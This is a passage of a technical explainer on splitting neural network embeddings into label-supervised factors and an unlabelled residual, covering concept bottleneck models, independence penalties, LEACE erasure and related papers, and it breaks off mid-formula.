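# Splitting neural network embeddings into known factors and a residual

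## What does it mean to split an embedding into known factors and a remainder?

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a vector of numbers called an embedding. For example, a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, enters the network as 784 brightness values. A few layers later, its embedding might have twelve numbers, and the layers after that work only from those twelve. In an ordinary network, training rather than a person determines what each number stands for, and information about any one property of the picture is often spread across many of them.

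Researchers can fix part of this in advance if they know something about the inputs. The properties in which inputs differ are called factors of variation. For handwritten digits, they include which digit it is, how far the writing slants and how thick the stroke is. A factor is known if the data has annotations for it. Each of the 70,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has a label from 0 to 9 but no annotation for slant or stroke width, so only digit class is a known factor among these three.

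Splitting an embedding means writing it as z = (s, r), where the supervised part s is the group of dimensions that training ties to the labels, and the residual part r is the group with no annotated target. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (Cheung, Bansal and colleagues, 2014) does this for handwritten digits. Its network compresses an image into ten numbers for the class and two free ones, then redraws the image from all twelve. The label "5" doesn't specify how a particular five was written, so training the network to redraw images accurately leads it to encode the style in the free numbers. Changing one free number while holding the class fixed changed the drawn digit's slant or size, and changing the class while holding the free numbers fixed produced different digits in the same handwriting.

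People want three things from such a split. First, s should follow the labels, so that the digit can be read from it. Second, r should not repeat the label information, because if the class can also be read from r, editing s may not change the output. Third, s and r together should keep the information the task needs, whether the task is to reconstruct the image or to classify it. It is hard to meet the second and third requirements with the same r, because an r that is always zero can lose information the task needs, and an r that copies the whole image repeats the label information.

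### Mutual information and probes

Mutual information measures how much A and B repeat each other. It is the number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, written I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the uncertainty about A before learning B and H(A|B) is the uncertainty left afterwards. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (Ridgeway, 2016) gives an example with four shapes in four colours, where all sixteen combinations are equally frequent. Because the four shapes are equally likely, the uncertainty about shape is 2 bits.

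- All combinations occur: the colour gives no hint of the shape, so I(shape; colour) = 2 − 2 = 0 bits.
- Each shape has its own colour: the colour settles the shape, so I(shape; colour) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

For ten equally frequent digits, the uncertainty is about 3.3 bits, so an ideal split would have I(s; digit) ≈ 3.3 bits and I(r; digit) = 0.

Mutual information cannot always be reduced to zero. If one of Ridgeway's sixteen combinations is missing and the other fifteen stay equally frequent, the mutual information rises to about 0.07 bits, because one of the colours now rules out one of the shapes. Real data has many such dependencies, and Ridgeway gives the example of facial hair and gender. Similarly, if writers slant their 1s more than their 0s, slant carries some information about the digit, and so does any r that keeps the slant.

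A more practical check is to train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that tests what can be read from an embedding. For the digit network, one would train a probe to predict the class from r alone. Accuracy near 10%, the chance level, would suggest that r holds little information about the class, at least in a form this kind of probe can detect.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of synthetic benchmarks for models with annotated factors, includes a robot task whose annotations omit foot shape. For foot types absent from the model's training data, a probe recovered foot shape from the embeddings with 99% accuracy, although the model made little use of it. The probe's own training data also mattered, since probes trained on familiar foot types were only 30% to 90% accurate on these new ones.

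### Why labels are necessary

Annotation takes effort, so it would be convenient if a network could learn the factors without labels. Much work on disentanglement, the property that separate parts of an embedding carry separate factors, had this aim. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Later work usually dates the result to 2019, when the paper appeared at a conference.

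The digit example shows the reason. Suppose slant and stroke width are independent and each follows the same bell curve, centred on zero. Plot every image as a point with slant on one axis and width on the other, and the points form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

u = (slant + width)/√2 and v = (slant − width)/√2.

The cloud is still round, so u and v are again independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, though each mixes slant with width. We can convert u and v back into slant and width, then run the original process that turns slant and width into a picture. This combined process produces exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so the pictures alone give an algorithm no basis for choosing slant and width over u and v.

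The general proof applies even if the factors don't start with bell-curve distributions. It works by stretching each independent factor separately so that its distribution becomes a bell curve, rotating the stretched factors together, and then undoing the stretching. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many remixed sets of factors in which every coordinate depends on every true factor.

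Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not surprise specialists, and that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. So they also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

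Recording the slant of some images rules out u and v, since neither follows the recorded values. In a follow-up, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, pointed out that the impossibility result does not apply once some factor values are observed. Across more than 52,000 models, they found that as few as 100 labelled examples were enough to choose good models. Using the labels in training worked better, and both approaches still worked when each label had a 10% chance of being random.

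Digit labels, however, don't separate slant from stroke width. The rotation argument still holds inside r, and the same follow-up paper notes that methods like that of Cheung and colleagues leave the unlabelled factors entangled with one another. Two free numbers may happen to line up with slant and width, but the digit labels don't guarantee it.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) challenge the pessimistic reading in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They prove that factors are recoverable without labels under two main conditions, plus some smoothness conditions. Each factor must change the observation in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others, and all combinations of factor values must be possible. They illustrate the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. One can describe its position by its distances along the two sides, or by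 its distance and angle from the centre. Every pair of side distances is possible, but the largest distances from the centre occur only at angles towards the corners, so only the first description meets the condition.

In 720 training runs on synthetic data, models with the right-angle constraint often came close to perfect recovery, while models without it consistently failed. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, removing the same pressure toward right angles from a standard autoencoder method lowered a common disentanglement score from 0.53 to 0.18, although the higher score varied widely between runs.

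This is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which only rules out success without assumptions, because it adds assumptions that may well hold for some data. Its help in splitting an embedding into known and unknown factors is limited, since the recovered coordinates are unordered and unnamed, and someone still has to find out which one is the slant. The theory also concerns continuous factors, whereas digit class is discrete. Labels remain a standard remedy. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes auxiliary information as a central way to make factors recoverable, and Buenfil and Lila (2026), in *A Correlation Analysis Approach to Finding Interpretable Latent Representations*, cite the impossibility result as a reason to use supervised methods. Their annotations for brain scans are demographic, psychometric and behavioural measurements.

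### The concept bottleneck model

The simplest way to use annotations in a prediction task has no residual. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older design in which one network, g, predicts the known factors from the input x, and a second network, f, predicts the answer from those factors alone, so ŷ = f(g(x)). In the notation above, z = s and r is empty. The literature on these models calls the known factors "concepts". In one of the paper's two applications, g predicts ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, from a knee X-ray, and f uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. In the other, g predicts 112 attributes of a bird from a photograph, and f uses them to classify the bird as one of 200 species.

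Koh and colleagues trained the two networks in three ways. In the first, they fitted f on the true concept values. In the second, they fitted f on the values that g predicted. In the third, the joint version, they trained f and g together on a weighted sum of the concept error and the task error. On the X-rays, the joint version had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of the images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the other two versions.

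Probing an ordinary network for the concepts after training was less accurate than using a bottleneck model. Linear probes got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for the bottleneck models, and they also did worse on the X-ray variables.

Besides being legible, the design lets a person intervene by replacing a predicted concept with a chosen or true value, and the model then recomputes its answer. For example, if a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct that one entry and get a new grade. Supplying true values for two of the ten variables reduced the typical error in X-ray grading from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

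This does not work for every bottleneck model. In a joint model whose training gave the concepts little weight, inserting the true values slightly increased the error, because the numbers in the bottleneck no longer matched the concepts they were supposed to represent. An intervention also shows only how the model behaves, not what causes arthritis. Swelling may predict arthritis very well, and correcting its value may improve the grade, even if swelling does not cause the disease.

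### Why keep a residual

A bottleneck works well if the annotations cover what the task needs, a condition called completeness. Both of these applications are favourable because radiologists use the X-ray variables directly when they assign the grade, and the 112 attributes determine the bird species perfectly. Most tasks lack annotations this complete, since drawing up a full list of concepts takes expertise and applying it takes a lot of labour.

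Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss in accuracy by deleting annotations. They cut the number of concepts from 85 to 9 for animal pictures and from 112 to 22 for bird pictures, then trained several models on the full and reduced versions. The residual in their own model has 20 dimensions. The table shows how accurately each model named the animal or bird before any intervention.

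| | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.9% | 92.5% | 68.6% | 64.8% |
| Bottleneck only | 92.3% | 68.2% | 69.6% | 47.9% |
| Bottleneck with residual | 92.8% | 91.8% | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 76.2% | 100% | 84.9% |

The residual adds little when all the concepts are annotated. With only nine animal concepts, the plain bottleneck loses 24 points of accuracy, and the residual recovers nearly all of them. Better prediction of the nine concepts cannot explain the whole recovery, because a linear classifier given their true values reaches only 76.2%. For the birds, the true values of the 22 remaining attributes would be enough for 84.9%, well above any of the image models, so part of the shortfall comes from attributes the network predicts wrongly rather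 than from missing annotations. A residual can make up for both, and accuracy alone does not show how much it makes up for each.

Koh and colleagues had already suggested a remedy of this kind in 2020, a side channel from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. Models with such a channel are now known as hybrid concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues also noted the drawback that the side channel may carry information about the concept a user wants to correct. In that case, changing the concept's value in s does not change all the information the model uses.

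## How is part of an embedding made to track an annotated factor?

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. An autoencoder, which compresses an input into an embedding and rebuilds the input from it, normally has only a reconstruction loss. That loss is the same whichever dimensions carry the digit class and whichever carry the slant. To reserve some dimensions for a known factor, researchers add a second term that compares those dimensions with the annotations:

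total loss = reconstruction or task loss + γ × (mismatch between s and the labels)

The weight γ sets how much the labels count. The residual part r does not appear in the second term, so in this basic form only the first term affects it.

### A label loss on chosen dimensions

For a factor with separate classes, the usual mismatch is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. If the network gives the true digit a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.1, about 2.3. For a continuous factor such as slant, the squared difference from the recorded value is an obvious choice, though not always the best.

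In their study of few labels, Locatello and colleagues used a form of cross-entropy for every factor, including those with many values. They rescaled each factor to a value v between 0 and 1 and passed the matching dimension through the logistic function σ, which squeezes any number into that range. The loss for one dimension was

−[v log σ(s) + (1 − v) log(1 − σ(s))],

which is smallest when σ(s) equals v. The squared difference gave significantly worse results. If an embedding had more dimensions than there were factors, the loss covered only the first few and left the others free.

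They added this loss to variational autoencoders. The encoder of such a model turns an input into a small bell curve for each dimension rather than a single point, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw from those curves. Another term in the loss keeps the curves close to one standard bell curve, so that people can generate new inputs by decoding draws from it.

A designated dimension can also learn to track a factor from pairs of inputs, without recorded values of that factor. In *Improving Latent Representations via Explicit Disentanglement*, Hejna, Vangipuram and Liu rotated handwritten digits by up to 60 degrees in either direction and compressed each image into eleven numbers, one reserved for rotation. They paired two copies of the same digit at different angles, and the decoder had to rebuild the first copy from the first copy's rotation number and the second copy's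 other ten numbers. Because the second copy has a different angle, the decoder can get the correct angle only from the reserved number.

A linear classifier could then predict the digit class from the free numbers with 84% accuracy, compared with 38% for an ordinary variational autoencoder. Rotation is the known factor in this experiment, so the class belongs in the residual and higher accuracy is better. The study is small and gives one figure per method, without error bars.

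### How many labels are enough?

Locatello and colleagues used four standard image collections in which every factor value is known. They used the values as labels for only 100 or 1,000 images per collection (100 images were between 0.01% and 0.5% of a collection). They compared two uses of these labels. In the first, they trained 23,040 models without labels and used the labels only to pick the best ones. In the second, they trained 28,800 models with the label loss and held back a tenth of the labels to choose between the models.

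The table shows how often the second approach beat the first with 100 labelled images, across data sets and disentanglement scores.

| Labels for 100 images | Training on labels won |
|---|---|
| Exact values of all factors | 70.5% |
| Coarse values, at most five per factor | 64.8% |
| Each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Exact values of only two factors | 50.0% |

Another 240 models, which had no decoder and were trained only on the labelled images, did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images.

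The last row of the table is closest to the split in this report, where some factors have no annotations. In that row, training on 100 labels was no better than using them for selection, although training did better 62.6% of the time with 1,000 labels. The disentanglement scores also cover all the factors together, and the paper says it is unclear how to adapt them to a model that separates only some factors from the rest. The finding that 100 labels can suffice is therefore best supported when every factor of a few images can be annotated. The paper advises labeling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

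Simon and colleagues' 2026 theory, covered in the previous section, does not need labels under certain conditions. However, experiments by Buenfil and Lila, whose method PLiCCA is discussed below, suggest that a few hundred labels may be too few when the annotations are only loosely related to the images.

### A label variable in a generative model

A different approach is to make the label one of the ingredients from which the model generates an image. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, did this in a variational autoencoder they called M2. In the notation used here, M2 generates a digit in three steps:

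1. It draws a class s, such as "4", according to how common each class is.
2. It draws the residual r from a standard bell curve, independently of the class.
3. A decoder turns s and r into an image.

The encoder runs in the other direction, from the image x to s and r. Its classifier, q(s|x), gives each class a probability, and another part computes r from the image and a class.

For a labelled image, the model uses the true class. The loss, L(x, s), is then mainly the reconstruction error plus a penalty for moving r away from the bell curve. Since the decoder already receives the class, storing it again in r would increase this penalty without improving the reconstructed image.

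For an unlabelled image, the model tries every class and weights the results by the classifier's probabilities:

U(x) = Σₛ q(s|x) L(x, s) − H(q(s|x)),

where H is the uncertainty of the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 9, but the decoder can rebuild it much better as a 9. Training then moves probability towards 9. This is how images without labels can improve the classifier. It has a price, because the model has to evaluate each unlabelled image once for every class.

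The classifier does not appear in the labelled loss L(x, s), so the labels would never train it directly. Kingma and colleagues therefore added the classifier's cross-entropy on the labelled images to the loss, with a weight α that they set by hand.

*Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) criticises the fix because the generative model does not justify the extra term. It argues that M2 is really two models with separate goals, and that the imbalance between them limits its accuracy. Kingma and colleagues had argued that the term follows from the model if one also treats the class probabilities as unknown and gives them a prior distribution. Even if one accepts that derivation, one still has to choose the term's weight.

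Reserving a variable for a factor isn't enough to make it track that factor. If M2 is trained without any labels, its class variable can become uninformative, according to *Semi-unsupervised Learning of Human Activity using Deep Generative Models* (2018). The model then behaves much like an ordinary variational autoencoder, and everything it stores about the image is in r.

### Separating classes on only some dimensions

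The methods above decide in advance which dimension belongs to which factor. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, leave the assignment to training. Their loss takes two groups of inputs that differ in some factor, such as video game characters with two different hair types. For each dimension of the embedding, it compares the distance between the groups with the spread inside them:

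F = (n₁ + n₂ − 2) × Σ nᵢ(mean of group i − overall mean)² / Σ (value − mean of its own group)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs in the two groups. Statisticians use this ratio to test whether two groups have the same mean. If the means are equal, F follows a known distribution, which gives Φ, the probability of a smaller F than the one observed. If Φ is close to 1, such a clear separation would rarely occur by chance.

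For example, suppose each group has five inputs, with values at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 around the group's mean. If the two means are 1 apart, F is 4 and Φ is about 0.92. If they are 3 apart, F is 36 and Φ is about 0.9997. The loss sums −ln Φ, which falls from about 0.08 to about 0.0003 between these cases. Once two groups are clearly apart, moving them further apart barely lowers the loss.

The loss counts only the d dimensions on which the two groups are already best separated, and d was 2 in the disentanglement experiments. This makes sense because two characters with different hair may have the same armour and weapon, and pushing them apart on every dimension would hide what they share.

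Scoring dimensions one at a time also helps with the rotation problem from the previous section. Many older losses depend only on distances between points, which rotation doesn't change. An embedding rotated 45 degrees, so that each axis mixes hair and armour, can therefore score as well as one that keeps them on separate axes. The F-statistic loss generally gives the two embeddings different scores.

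Ridgeway and Mozer tested the F-statistic loss on game characters with seven factors and on photographs of toys with three. The annotations recorded which images matched on a factor but didn't name the factor. They measured modularity, the degree to which each dimension carries information about only one factor, and explicitness, the accuracy with which a linear classifier can read the factors from the embedding. The F-statistic loss had better modularity than two distance-based losses on both data sets and better explicitness on the toys. All the methods had near-perfect explicitness on the characters.

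It also beat several versions of an autoencoder on the characters, but Ridgeway and Mozer point out that this comparison is unfair because the autoencoder received no labels.

Splitting an embedding into s and r with this method requires finding out after training which dimensions carry which factor. The experiments also had no reconstruction loss, so training did not specifically encourage the dimensions that were not chosen to preserve the rest of the image. Ridgeway and Mozer note that their loss combines easily with a reconstruction loss, which would encourage this.

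### Rotating a layer so that its axes match concepts

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) directly uses the freedom to rotate. Its method replaces batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks that gives each dimension an average of zero and the same spread. Batch normalisation doesn't remove correlations between dimensions, so the cloud of embeddings may still be long and thin, and the directions from its centre to two unrelated groups of images can then be almost the same.

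Concept whitening first removes the correlations. For an embedding z with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

The result has the same spread in every direction and no correlation between any two dimensions. It also keeps both properties after any rotation, which was the source of the trouble in the example of slant and stroke width. Here the labels settle the choice. For each concept j, the method takes a set of example images and searches for an axis qⱼ on which they have high values:

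maximise Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j), with all axes at right angles.

The examples can come from a separate collection, so the images for the main task don't need concept labels. In a layer with d dimensions and k concepts, the other d − k axes have no target and act as a residual. Chen and colleagues report that after they added this component to a trained network, it was about as accurate as the original with at most one more pass through the training data.

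An axis can track a concept only as well as the layer represents it. In early layers, the "airplane" axis responded to white or silver objects on a blue background, because the network had not yet computed any feature closer to "airplane". Anyone who reads that axis as "airplane" will therefore mistake other white objects against a blue sky for airplanes.

Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, so if two concepts are correlated, as facial hair and gender are, their axes cannot both track them exactly.

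### When the labels pull too hard

All of these methods must balance the labels against the rest of the training signal. A very strong label loss makes the supervised part fit the training labels almost perfectly, but Talbot, Dunson and colleagues (2020) show in *Supervised Autoencoders Learn Robust Joint Factor Models of Neural Activity* that this fit can be misleading if the label helps to determine the embedding itself.

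Researchers recorded brain activity from electrodes in 11 brain regions of 26 mice. They wanted a few factors that would both describe the activity and predict a label, which was either whether the mouse was under stress or whether it carried a mutation used to model bipolar disorder. In one version, the input was 3,696 measurements for each second of recording. A single label has little influence next to thousands of measurements, so researchers often multiply its part of the loss by a large weight μ.

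Talbot and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining the factors. The first, which they call local supervision, treats the factors s of each training example as free numbers and chooses them to fit the activity x and the label y together. In a simple linear version, this means minimising

‖x − Ws‖² + μ‖y − Ds‖²

over s as well as over the matrices W and D. The second, encoded supervision, requires s = A(x), where the encoder A receives only the brain activity. The label still influences training, because the network has to choose an A whose output predicts y. But once the encoder is fixed, an example has the same factors whether or not anyone knows its label.

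With local supervision and a very large μ, the second term forces Ds to equal y almost exactly, whatever the brain activity was. For a new mouse with an unknown label, that term is missing and s must be inferred from x alone. The factors then change sharply, an effect Talbot and colleagues call factor dragging. In the linear case, which has an exact solution, local supervision uses all the variation in the labels to choose the factors, while encoded supervision uses only the part that x can predict linearly.

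They first showed this on simulated data with three true factors, the largest of which was unrelated to the label. The models could represent only two factors. As μ grew, the locally supervised model's error on the label disappeared when it was given the label, but without the label its predictions improved slightly and then got worse. The encoded version predicted better and was less sensitive to μ.

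The table gives results for mice not used in training. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The first row is a baseline that finds the factors without labels, then fits a classifier to them.

| Method | Mutation, AUC | Stress, AUC | Reconstruction error (mutation model, stress model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors first, classifier afterwards | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.21, 0.21 |
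| Local supervision | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.21, 0.21 |
| Encoded supervision | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.29, 0.28 |

With a second model of brain activity, the gap on stress was even larger, 0.94 against 0.53. Local supervision might have done better with a carefully tuned μ, but Talbot and colleagues lacked the resources to tune it. They expect tuning would make it at least match the baseline in the first row, though matching that baseline would still leave it well behind on stress.

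Encoded supervision is therefore the safer choice, but in the table it reconstructs the activity less well. These models had only five factors, and using some of them to predict the label left less capacity to reconstruct the rest of the activity. Separate residual dimensions could reduce this conflict. In any design, a good fit between s and the labels is weak evidence that s tracks the factor unless the model computes s from the input alone and is tested on new examples.

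### Ordering coordinates by their correlation with annotations

The methods so far require researchers to have a clear idea of which annotations matter. When each person has 150 questionnaire answers and test scores, most may be unrelated to a brain scan, and the useful ones may overlap. Buenfil and Lila's 2026 method, partially linear invertible canonical correlation analysis (PLiCCA), is meant for this situation.

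Canonical correlation analysis is a classical technique that takes two sets of measurements on the same subjects and finds a combination of each, such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. PLiCCA keeps the combinations of annotations linear but lets a neural network compute the combinations of the scan. If x is the scan and a is the list of annotations, it looks for an encoder g and weights θ that

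maximise Σᵢ (correlation between gᵢ(x) and θᵢᵀa)²,

on the condition that a decoder can rebuild x from g(x) with little error.

Buenfil and Lila prove that this problem is equivalent to a regression, provided that the embedding keeps a minimum amount of variation in every direction. In practice they solve an easier approximation, in three steps:

1. They train the encoder, a decoder f and a matrix of weights B to minimise ‖g(x) − Bᵀa‖² plus a weighted reconstruction error. A penalty sets all of an annotation's weights to zero if it contributes little, so each coordinate ends up paired with a short list of annotations.
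2. They discard coordinates that hardly vary.
3. They rotate and rescale the remaining coordinates so that these are uncorrelated, and sort them by how strongly each correlates with its combination of annotations.

The first term alone would have a useless solution, in which both g(x) and B are zero. The reconstruction error prevents this. During training, the decoder receives g(x) with random noise added, so a coordinate has to vary by more than the noise to be useful to the decoder.

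As in Talbot and colleagues' encoded supervision, the encoder never receives the annotations, so it can process a new scan from someone who hasn't filled in a questionnaire. The sorting also makes the border between s and r gradual. The first coordinates are the most closely tied to the annotations, and the last ones may be almost unrelated to them. If the annotations are irrelevant to the scans, B becomes zero and the model is an ordinary variational autoencoder.

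Buenfil and Lila first tested PLiCCA on small synthetic images of rings that varied in hole size, width, contrast and ellipticity. Each of the 300 training images had 30 annotations, of which 28 were noise. The other two were correlated with contrast (0.9) and ellipticity (0.7). In a typical run, the first two coordinates controlled contrast and ellipticity and were paired with the right annotations.

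On new images, PLiCCA's two correlations added up to 0.96 on average, compared with 0.68 for the best competing methods. The relationships built into the data would allow a sum of 1.6. This task is harder than the one Locatello and colleagues set, because the annotations are noisy and there are no extra unlabelled images.

On brain scans of 700 people, the first coordinate matched a combination of processing speed, card-sorting scores, drinking and sedative use. Earlier research had found a similar pattern. But the correlations were weak: for measurements of how activity in different brain regions varies together, the first ten added up to only 1.14 out of a possible 10.

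Two competing methods without a decoder reached 1.69 and 1.86 on the same data. Buenfil and Lila report that PLiCCA had the highest correlations among the methods that can reconstruct the scan, but that a deep canonical correlation autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error on these measurements. They still describe PLiCCA as the best of this group.

### Adding a residual to a concept bottleneck

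In a hybrid concept bottleneck model, the residual serves a prediction rather than a reconstruction. Marcou and colleagues trace the design to work by Mahinpei and colleagues in 2021. With joint training, a hybrid model for birds works as follows:

1. The network processes a photograph and produces s, its predictions for annotated attributes such as wing colour.
2. It also produces r, a list of numbers with no annotated target.
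3. It joins the two lists, and a final predictor f computes the species from both, so ŷ = f(s, r).
4. A label loss compares s with the annotated attributes, and a task loss compares ŷ with the true species. The label loss trains the part of the network that computes s, while the task loss trains the whole network.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) adds the residual at a different point. It starts from an ordinary network that is already trained, whose embedding of the photograph we can call h(x). It computes concept values s from this embedding and trains a simple predictor f to give a score to each species from s alone. Then it freezes both parts and trains a linear predictor w on the original embedding to make up for the remaining error:

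ŷ = f(s) + w(h(x))

Suppose the concepts give "crow" a score of 2.0 and the residual predictor w adds 0.7, for a total of 2.7. Dropping w leaves the concept-based score at 2.0, because f was trained before w. The contributions in a hybrid model can't be separated by simple subtraction, because its predictor f has learned to use s and r together, and the effect of a wing colour on the answer may depend on the values in r.

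The order of training also matters. In the post-hoc model, the concept predictor is trained first, and w is then fitted to what the predictor leaves unexplained. In a jointly trained hybrid, both parts are trained at once, so if wing colour is useful for the task, the network may store it in r even though s already has a place for it.

The post-hoc design has a similar problem, because w receives all of h(x), including any information about the concepts. If the concept part misjudges the wing colour, w can partly compensate using the same embedding. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested a linear w on data sets where correcting the concepts of a plain post-hoc model had worked poorly. Adding the residual slightly improved the predictions but did not make the corrections noticeably more effective. In their basic form, neither design penalises the residual for repeating what s already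 contains.

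## How are the known factors kept out of the remaining dimensions?

Training s on the labels does not by itself remove label information from r. The label loss does not involve r, and the reconstruction or task loss does not rise when r repeats information in s. The encoder also usually computes s and r from the same earlier layer, and training on the labels makes the known factor easy to extract from that layer.

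In *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained a network on photographs of the retina to represent a patient's age group in four dimensions and the camera model in twelve others, with a separate label loss for each set of dimensions. A classifier could then identify the camera from the age dimensions with an accuracy 28 percentage points above chance, compared with 45 points from the camera dimensions. Training with age labels had done little to keep camera information out of the age dimensions, and the same can happen in a residual that has no labels.

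Most remedies add a third term to the loss, λ × D(s, r), where D measures how strongly s and r depend on each other across a batch of inputs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The choice of D matters because many measures miss some kinds of dependence.

### Orthogonality, zero covariance and independence

A penalty on the cosine between s and r does not ensure that they hold different information. The cosine is zero whenever the two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Suppose a number a varies from image to image, and the network outputs s = a·(1, 0) and r = a·(0, 1). For an image with a = 3, the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 3). The cosine and the penalty are zero for every image, but a can be read from either part, so r repeats everything in s.

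Covariance measures whether two numbers tend to rise and fall together across inputs. It catches this case, because the first coordinate of s and the second coordinate of r are always equal. But it can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. Let s be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let r = s². Then

cov(s, r) = E[s·r] − E[s]·E[r] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0.

Yet r gives a lot of information about s. If r is 0, s must be 0, and if r is 1, s must be −1 or 1. The uncertainty about s is 1.585 bits before learning r. Afterward, it is 1 bit two-thirds of the time and 0 bits otherwise, or 0.667 bits on average. The mutual information is therefore 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

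Independence means that knowing r doesn't change the probability of any value of s, or equivalently that I(s;r) = 0. This is a stronger condition than zero covariance, because dependent variables can also have zero covariance. Papers don't always distinguish these terms, and some call two dimensions orthogonal when their values have zero covariance across inputs, so it is worth checking the formula for any loss described as enforcing independence, including the one used for the 8-billion-parameter language model covered later.

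### The cross-covariance penalty

Cheung and colleagues penalised the covariance between every supervised dimension and every free one:

C = ½ Σᵢⱼ [ (1/N) Σₙ (sᵢⁿ − s̄ᵢ)(rⱼⁿ − r̄ⱼ) ]²

Here n runs over the N images in a batch, and s̄ᵢ and r̄ⱼ are batch averages. The expression in square brackets is the covariance between dimension i of s and dimension j of r. The total loss is the reconstruction error plus β times the cross-entropy on the labels plus γ times the penalty C. The penalty needs no extra network, and it worked with batches of only 50 images.

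Their digit network has two layers of 500 units on each side of its twelve-number embedding. With β and γ both set to 10, it classified 98.35% of the test digits correctly. The digits are a weak test of the penalty, because a residual of only two numbers has little room to repeat the class. Those two numbers captured handwriting style just as reliably without the penalty.

The Toronto Faces Database was a harder test. Of its 102,236 photographs, 4,178 are labeled with one of seven expressions. The embedding had seven dimensions for expression and 793 free ones, and the network had two layers of 2,000 units on each side of it. β was zero for images without labels. The free dimensions captured the person's identity, so Cheung and colleagues could hold r fixed, choose a new expression and generate a picture of the same person with that expression, even for people absent from the training data.

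Without the penalty, choosing a new expression left the picture unchanged, because the expression was also encoded across the hundreds of free dimensions and the decoder relied on those. Cheung and colleagues could avoid this by using fewer than ten free dimensions, but training then had much more difficulty converging, and the reconstructions were much worse than with a large residual and the penalty.

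A third network was trained on photographs of 337 people, labelled by camera position (13 positions) and lighting (19 conditions). Its 793 free dimensions preserved clothing, skin tone and hairstyle when the camera position changed, though the pictures it produced were blurry.

All this evidence is visual. The redrawn faces show that the decoder used s for the expression, but Cheung and colleagues did not report how well a probe could predict the expression from r.

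The penalty can also miss class information in the free dimensions. If the network is confident about each class, C is close to zero whenever the average of r is the same for every class. Suppose a free dimension is always 1 or −1 for a 4 and 3 or −3 for a 9, with both signs equally common. Both averages are zero, so C is zero, but the absolute value still identifies the digit.

### Linear erasure in one step

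If the network is already trained, a formula can remove the covariance between r and a label without further training. This is the idea behind least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). For a single numerical label, let c be the list of covariances between the label and each dimension of r, let V be the covariance matrix of r, and let μ be its mean. The new residual is

r′ = r − c · [cᵀV⁻¹(r − μ)] / [cᵀV⁻¹c].

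If the dimensions of r are uncorrelated with equal variance, and only the first covaries with the label, the formula replaces that dimension with its average and leaves the rest unchanged. In general, of all linear formulas that make the covariance with the label exactly zero, it makes the smallest average squared change to r. A linear regression from the result, r′, to the label can then do no better than always predicting the label's average.

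This guarantee covers only linear predictors of s. If r = s², the covariance is already zero and the formula returns r unchanged, so a later nonlinear layer may still use the information r contains about s.

### Following the two forces in a linear model

Su, Knowles and Rabadan (2024), in *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis*, describe a model simple enough to show exactly how supervision and separation interact. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. Their extension, sisPCA, finds a separate set of directions Uⱼ for each part of the embedding, so that Zⱼ = XUⱼ, where X holds the centred data with one input per row. The linear version solves

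maximise Σⱼ tr(ZⱼᵀKⱼZⱼ) − λ Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖ZᵢᵀZⱼ‖².

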